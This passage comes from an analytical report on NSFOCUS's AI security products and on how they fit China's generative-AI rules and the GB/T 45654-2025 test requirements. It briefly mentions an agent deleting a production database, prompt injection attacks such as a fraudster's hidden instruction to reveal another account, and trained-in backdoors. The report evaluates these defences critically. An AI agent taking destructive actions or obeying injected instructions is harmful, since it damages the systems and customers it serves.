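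The launch coverage doesn't say whether AI-DR sits between an agent and its tools, whether it can stop an action or only report it, or which agents it supports. In security product names, "DR" usually stands for "detection and response", which would suggest that AI-DR watches for bad behaviour and then reacts. With an agent that can delete a database in nine seconds, it matters a great deal whether AI-DR reacts before or after the action is carried out.

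Some protections don't depend on AI-DR. NSFOCUS advises customers to give agents their own managed identities, grant them only the permissions they need, and limit how often they can act. At PocketOS, a credential that worked only in the test environment would have prevented the deletion regardless of what the agent did.

### What does "over 99% accuracy" mean?

NSFOCUS says AI-UTM identifies sensitive information with more than 99% accuracy, a claim it also made in October 2025. Its English product pages give no test set or error rates, so a buyer can't tell what the company measured.

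The figures in this example are hypothetical, not measurements of AI-UTM. Suppose the bank's chatbot handles 100,000 messages, 100 of which contain sensitive information. Suppose the detector catches 99% of the sensitive messages (its sensitivity) and passes 99% of the harmless ones (its specificity).

| | Sensitive messages | Harmless messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector raises an alert | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
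| Detector raises no alert | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alerts are correct, or about 9%. The detector is rarely wrong about any one message, but so many messages are harmless that false alarms greatly outnumber real finds. Staff who have to read eleven alerts to find one real problem may start to ignore the alerts. If the gateway automatically blocks every match, it also blocks 999 harmless messages.

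The result depends heavily on how common sensitive messages are. If 10,000 of the 100,000 messages were sensitive, the same detector would raise 9,900 correct alerts and 900 false ones, so about 92% would be correct. A test set with many account numbers could therefore produce a much better figure than an ordinary day at the bank.

"Accuracy" can also mean the share of all messages that a detector classifies correctly. By that measure, a detector that never raised an alert would score 99.9% in the first example, despite missing every sensitive message. The bank should ask NSFOCUS for separate sensitivity and specificity figures for each type of data, because card numbers have a fixed format and are much easier to recognise than a customer's description of an illness.

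### Deployments and the Gartner placement

The most detailed deployment case involves an unnamed telecom operator. NSFOCUS says AI-UTM intercepted more than 95% of advanced prompt injection attacks there, cut unplanned computing costs by 30% and shortened incident investigations by 60%. The June 2026 release doesn't describe the attacks, the period or the method of counting.

The 95% interception rate is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured. Nobody can count undetected attacks in live traffic, so a reliable rate requires a test with known attacks. The figure also doesn't show how many legitimate requests AI-UTM blocked. And it gives less protection against a persistent attacker than it may seem to. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 14 attempts would have a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once. Gartner (2026),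 the research firm, implied that reliability is a wider problem for such defences when it predicted faster adoption as runtime protection and gateways "become more reliable".

The release describes the savings as 30% of unplanned computing costs in one place and "up to 30%" of operational costs in another. These could be very different amounts. If unplanned use made up a tenth of the operator's computing bill, cutting it by 30% would save only 3% of that bill.

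NSFOCUS says the operator's case appears in a May 2026 report by the research firm Forrester, which interviewed NSFOCUS for it. The interview shows that Forrester thought NSFOCUS worth consulting about the Chinese market, but not that Forrester measured AI-UTM's performance.

NSFOCUS gives much less detail about three other cases: a city government's "City Brain" AI service, a bank's automated investment adviser and customer service, and a manufacturer's research and production systems. It says its platform protects the bank's systems from prompts that try to steal private information, and the manufacturer's from destructive commands and leaks of core processes. Each case is one sentence long, with no customer name, date or result. The cases show what uses NSFOCUS is selling its products for, but readers can't check how large the deployments are or how well they work.

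In September 2026 NSFOCUS announced that Gartner had placed it among the "Specialists" in an Emerging Market Quadrant report on established vendors of AI application security. This format sorts vendors into market shapers, pacesetters, pioneers and specialists. Gartner's *Navigate Emerging Technology Markets With Confidence* explains that the firm uses it for markets that are still taking shape, and its better-known Magic Quadrant for mature ones.

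Like IDC's evaluation of AI-Scan, the placement shows that NSFOCUS is a relevant supplier but doesn't measure how well its products work. According to *Akto named pioneer in Gartner's AI security quadrant* (Mitchell, 2026), Gartner's companion report on startups defines the market by three functions: finding AI systems, testing them and defending them while they run. NSFOCUS has at least one product for each. Gartner warns against reading its reports as endorsements or statements of fact, in a disclaimer that the Taiwanese security company CyCraft (2026) printed when it announced its own placement in the startup report.

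## How do the products fit Chinese regulatory demands?

AI-Scan's content tests and much of the filtering in AI-UTM and AI-GR address Chinese rules on what a public AI service may produce. The service provider must comply with these rules, so the bank is responsible for its chatbot whichever security products it buys.

### Who has to file

The main rules are in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which seven Chinese central government bodies issued on 10 July 2023 and which took effect on 15 August. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Under Article 17, the provider of a service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm. The Measures don't define that phrase, so a bank may have to ask the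 regulator whether it covers a chatbot that only answers questions about accounts and cards.

The Measures don't apply to an organisation that develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the public. The bank could therefore give its staff a model for summarising loan documents without filing the model, though data-protection law would still apply. The manufacturer in one of NSFOCUS's cases, which is guarding its own research systems, probably has nothing to file either and would be buying protection for its own security.

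Providers of services to the public file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. An application that simply calls an already filed model, for instance through an API, only needs to register with the CAC's local office. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 applications or functions had registered, according to the CAC's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Of these, 133 filings and 224 registrations were added in September and October. A bank that rents a filed model would normally register, and would have to display the model's name and number prominently.

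A provider without the required permits can lose its customers before a regulator acts. In July 2023, a leading app store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps with ChatGPT-related services and told developers that they lacked the permits needed in China, according to 解石坡 and 赵攀's *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023), an analysis by the law firm Han Kun.

The CAC's November 2026 notice still cites the Interim Measures as the basis for filing, but the CAC is also fully revising the broader Internet Information Services Measures, in force since 2000, and held a second consultation on the draft in July 2026. 第一财经's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026) reports that the draft has a new section on "intelligent information services", including rules on labelling AI-generated content and responding to larger AI safety risks. The draft would also hold internet services to mandatory national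 standards. GB/T 45654-2025, the basis of AI-Scan's templates, is a recommended standard, as the T in its number indicates, so that clause alone wouldn't make it compulsory.

### What the standard requires

GB/T 45654-2025 is only a recommended standard, but providers have good reason to follow it because it is meant to support filing, testing and evaluation. The standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), was released on 25 April 2025 and took effect on 1 November. It is based on TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (SAC/TC260, 2024), a technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, says in a note on its English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, that it is unclear how enforceable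 the stricter parts are, given fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies replace their models.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health |
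| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Harming someone's reputation, privacy or health |
| Failing the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Seriously inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance |

To prepare for an assessment, a provider builds a library of at least 10,000 keywords covering the 17 risks under core values and discrimination, and updates it at least weekly. It also builds three banks of test questions and updates them at least monthly. The questions must cover every language the service supports and every kind of output, including pictures and sound.

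| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark | AI-Scan template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated content | 2,000, covering all 31 risks | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable in each check | Generated content |
| Questions to refuse | 500, covering 17 risks | 300 checked by people | At least 95% refused | Refusal |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 checked by people | At most 5% refused | Non-refusal |

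The questions a model must answer cover subjects such as China's political system, ethnic groups, history, heroic martyrs, gender, age, occupation and health. Without them, a provider could pass by making the model refuse anything that sounded political. A model that refused every question would score 100% on the refusal test but fail the non-refusal test.

The main text of the standard sets the 90% mark. The 95% and 5% marks come from an appendix of reference methods, so their formal status is weaker, but a model has to meet all of them to comply under those methods.

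Suppose a model gives 930 acceptable answers out of 1,000 (93%), refuses 282 of 300 questions it should refuse (94%), and refuses 12 of 300 it should answer (4%). It fails only the second test, where it falls three refusals short of the required 95% (285 of 300), but that failure alone makes its output non-compliant overall.

A model that falls short of the standard can still pass a 300-question test by chance. If it would refuse 94% of the questions in a very large bank, it would pass on a random draw of 300 about 28% of the time. With three fresh draws, it would more likely than not pass at least once. AI-Scan makes repeated runs easy, so anyone relying on a pass should ask how many attempts came before it.

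### How closely AI-Scan matches the standard

Three of AI-Scan's content templates match the three tests. The fourth, for full content compliance, presumably runs them all. In its walk-through, NSFOCUS doesn't give the number of questions in each template, their spread across the 31 risks or how often it updates them, and it doesn't mention pictures, audio or video. The company's library of over 100,000 test cases is far larger than the standard's minimum, but it could still have too few questions on a particular risk.

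People have to check at least 1,600 answers, 1,000 on generated content and 300 in each of the two refusal tests, so software can't complete the tests alone. AI-Scan can collect the answers and score them, and reviewers can then correct its mistakes in the report. This saves clerical work, but a provider that exports the automatic scores without reading the answers has not followed the standard's method.

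The tests also have to target the model itself, because the standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing. Putting AI-UTM or AI-GR in front of a weak model therefore wouldn't raise its score. For this assessment, the bank should give AI-Scan the model's own address, not the gateway's.

A specialised model may need different questions from those in a general template. If the bank wants its chatbot to discuss only banking, the standard lets it leave irrelevant subjects, such as geography, out of the questions to answer, as long as the questions to refuse cover them. A general template would count a refusal to discuss geography as a failure. The bank could avoid this by importing its own questions into AI-Scan. 魏光辉, 陈宇杰 and colleagues (2026) make a broader case for tailored tests in *基于业务场景的大模型安全风险评估体系研究*. They propose an assessment that varies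 with a model's business use, industry and local rules, and have tried it in the power industry.

AI-Scan's file and component scans match the standard less closely. Under the standard, providers should regularly audit the security of their development frameworks and code, which the component scan can help with, and check the model for backdoors. The suggested remedies for backdoors, such as fine-tuning and machine unlearning (making a model forget something it has learned), change the model's learned behaviour, so the drafters evidently had trained-in backdoors in mind. AI-Scan's file search can't detect these.

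Much of the standard concerns training data, which a provider can't assess by questioning a finished model. For each type of data, reviewers check at least 4,000 items by hand, and at least 96% must pass. They also look for evidence of consent or another legal basis for using personal information, and interview the person responsible for intellectual property. The automated tools NSFOCUS recommends for filtering training data may remove a prohibited paragraph or a phone number, but they can't replace missing consent records.

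### Duties after launch

The filters and logs are most useful for duties that continue while the service runs. The table combines duties from the Interim Measures and the standard.

| Duty | What the products can do | What the bank still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Check users' input for illegal content | AI-UTM and AI-GR check prompts | Publish its rules for suspending repeat offenders, and apply them |
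| Monitor for injection attacks and data theft | AI-UTM and AI-GR detect attacks | Investigate and fix the weakness |
| Deal with illegal output | AI-UTM and AI-GR check answers; AI-UTM also logs them | Have the model corrected and report to the authorities |
| Reassess the model after important updates | AI-Scan repeats the tests | Decide which updates count and review the answers |
| Handle complaints and monitor the service | Logs help staff trace a conversation | Employ enough people for the size of the service |

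To apply the suspension rule, the bank has to count each user's prohibited messages. A gateway in front of the model's API can do that only if the application passes on a user identifier.

Keeping logs creates legal risk. The Interim Measures require providers to keep records when they act against users' illegal activities, but forbid them from illegally retaining inputs that reveal a user's identity. NSFOCUS says its platform can generate audit reports to submit to regulators, but the bank still has to decide what it may lawfully keep and for how long.

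AI-UTM's list of more than 300,000 sensitive words is 30 times the minimum size of the standard's keyword library. The standard also requires at least 200 words for each core-values risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination. NSFOCUS publishes no breakdown of its list, so it is unclear whether the list meets these minimums.

### Services and the English sales pitch

NSFOCUS also helps with algorithm filing and service registration, and recommends professional services for compliance audits and manual content review. Algorithm filing comes under separate rules on recommendation algorithms, though a customer new to the system could easily confuse it with filing the service itself. An adviser can find missing records before a regulator does, and human reviewers can help with the 1,600 answers. The bank remains legally responsible for what it files. NSFOCUS doesn't report how many customers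 have completed a filing with its help.

These services suit the Chinese market of 2025, when the consultancy 数世咨询 found that demand for large-model security came mainly from compliance. It expected business needs to become a second source of demand.

NSFOCUS describes compliance differently to foreign buyers. On its English solution page, it promises alignment with the OWASP Top 10 for large models and with ISO 27001, and mentions "global and local regulations" without naming the Chinese standard. OWASP, a non-profit organisation, lists common security weaknesses in AI applications, such as prompt injection. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Buying a gateway doesn't give an organisation ISO 27001 certification. Neither the OWASP list nor ISO 27001 would help the bank show that its chatbot meets the Chinese content marks.

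### What a pass proves

A provider can show a pass as evidence to the authorities, who use the standard as a reference, but a pass isn't approval. An AI-Scan report can't determine whether a service needs filing, whether the documents are adequate or whether the authorities will accept the assessment. Officials can also inspect a service later and ask about its training data and algorithms.

A model that honestly passes the test at the 90% mark may still give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions. The rate in daily use should be much lower, because customers ask far fewer provocative questions than a test contains. But under Article 14 the bank must act promptly on any illegal content it discovers, and it can't defend a prohibited answer by citing the model's 90% score.

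Content rules and protection against attacks also have different aims. A customer who asks the bank's chatbot for a slogan against the socialist system is requesting prohibited speech but isn't attacking the bank's computers. The fraudster's hidden instruction to reveal another account may contain no politically sensitive words. The 31 risks cover harmful content and poor answers, while injection attacks appear separately, among the threats that a provider must monitor. CSET mostly translates 安全, which can mean "safety" or "security", as "safety" because the standard deals mainly with unforeseen problems and less with deliberate abuse.

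A model can therefore pass and still be easy to manipulate with disguised requests like those in the July 2026 evaluation that 科学网 reported. The bank would also need adversarial tests and, for an agent that can transfer money, limits on its actions.

A foreign buyer, such as a bank in Singapore, may want NSFOCUS's protection against prompt injection without a filter for content that harms China's national image. NSFOCUS says customers can adapt its detection rules and sensitive-word dictionaries. The buyer should check which Chinese political terms are active by default, and whether NSFGPT still applies the same restrictions after those terms are removed from the dictionaries.

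### NSFOCUS's part in writing standards

NSFOCUS helped draft an AI security evaluation framework for industry and information technology, according to AI云科技汇's promotional article *AI会“动手”了，安全怎么办？绿盟科技交出一份答卷* (2026), which doesn't specify which parts the company worked on. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance led the framework's release on 15 October 2026 under the guidance of the industry ministry's cybersecurity bureau.

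This framework is separate from GB/T 45654-2025. The 41 organisations listed as drafters of that standard include the security companies Sangfor, Topsec and Qihoo, but not NSFOCUS. Using the standard in AI-Scan therefore gives NSFOCUS no special authority to interpret it, and any competitor can build templates from the same published text.

A company that professionally tests and attacks AI systems can contribute useful knowledge to a standard. For example, it may know that a proposed test is easy to cheat or that attackers have switched to another method. It also gains if the final standard favours tests its scanner already performs or protections its gateway provides. The immediate gain may be modest, since 财闻 reported that AI security brings in a small share of revenue.

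There is no evidence that NSFOCUS shaped the framework in its favour, and such conflicts of interest are common in technical standards. For example, DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba Cloud helped to draft GB/T 45654-2025, which applies to services like their own. The bank faces a more practical conflict if NSFOCUS tests the bank's model, sells it the gateway and prepares its filing. A second company could repeat a sample of the tests, including some that NSFOCUS marked as passes.
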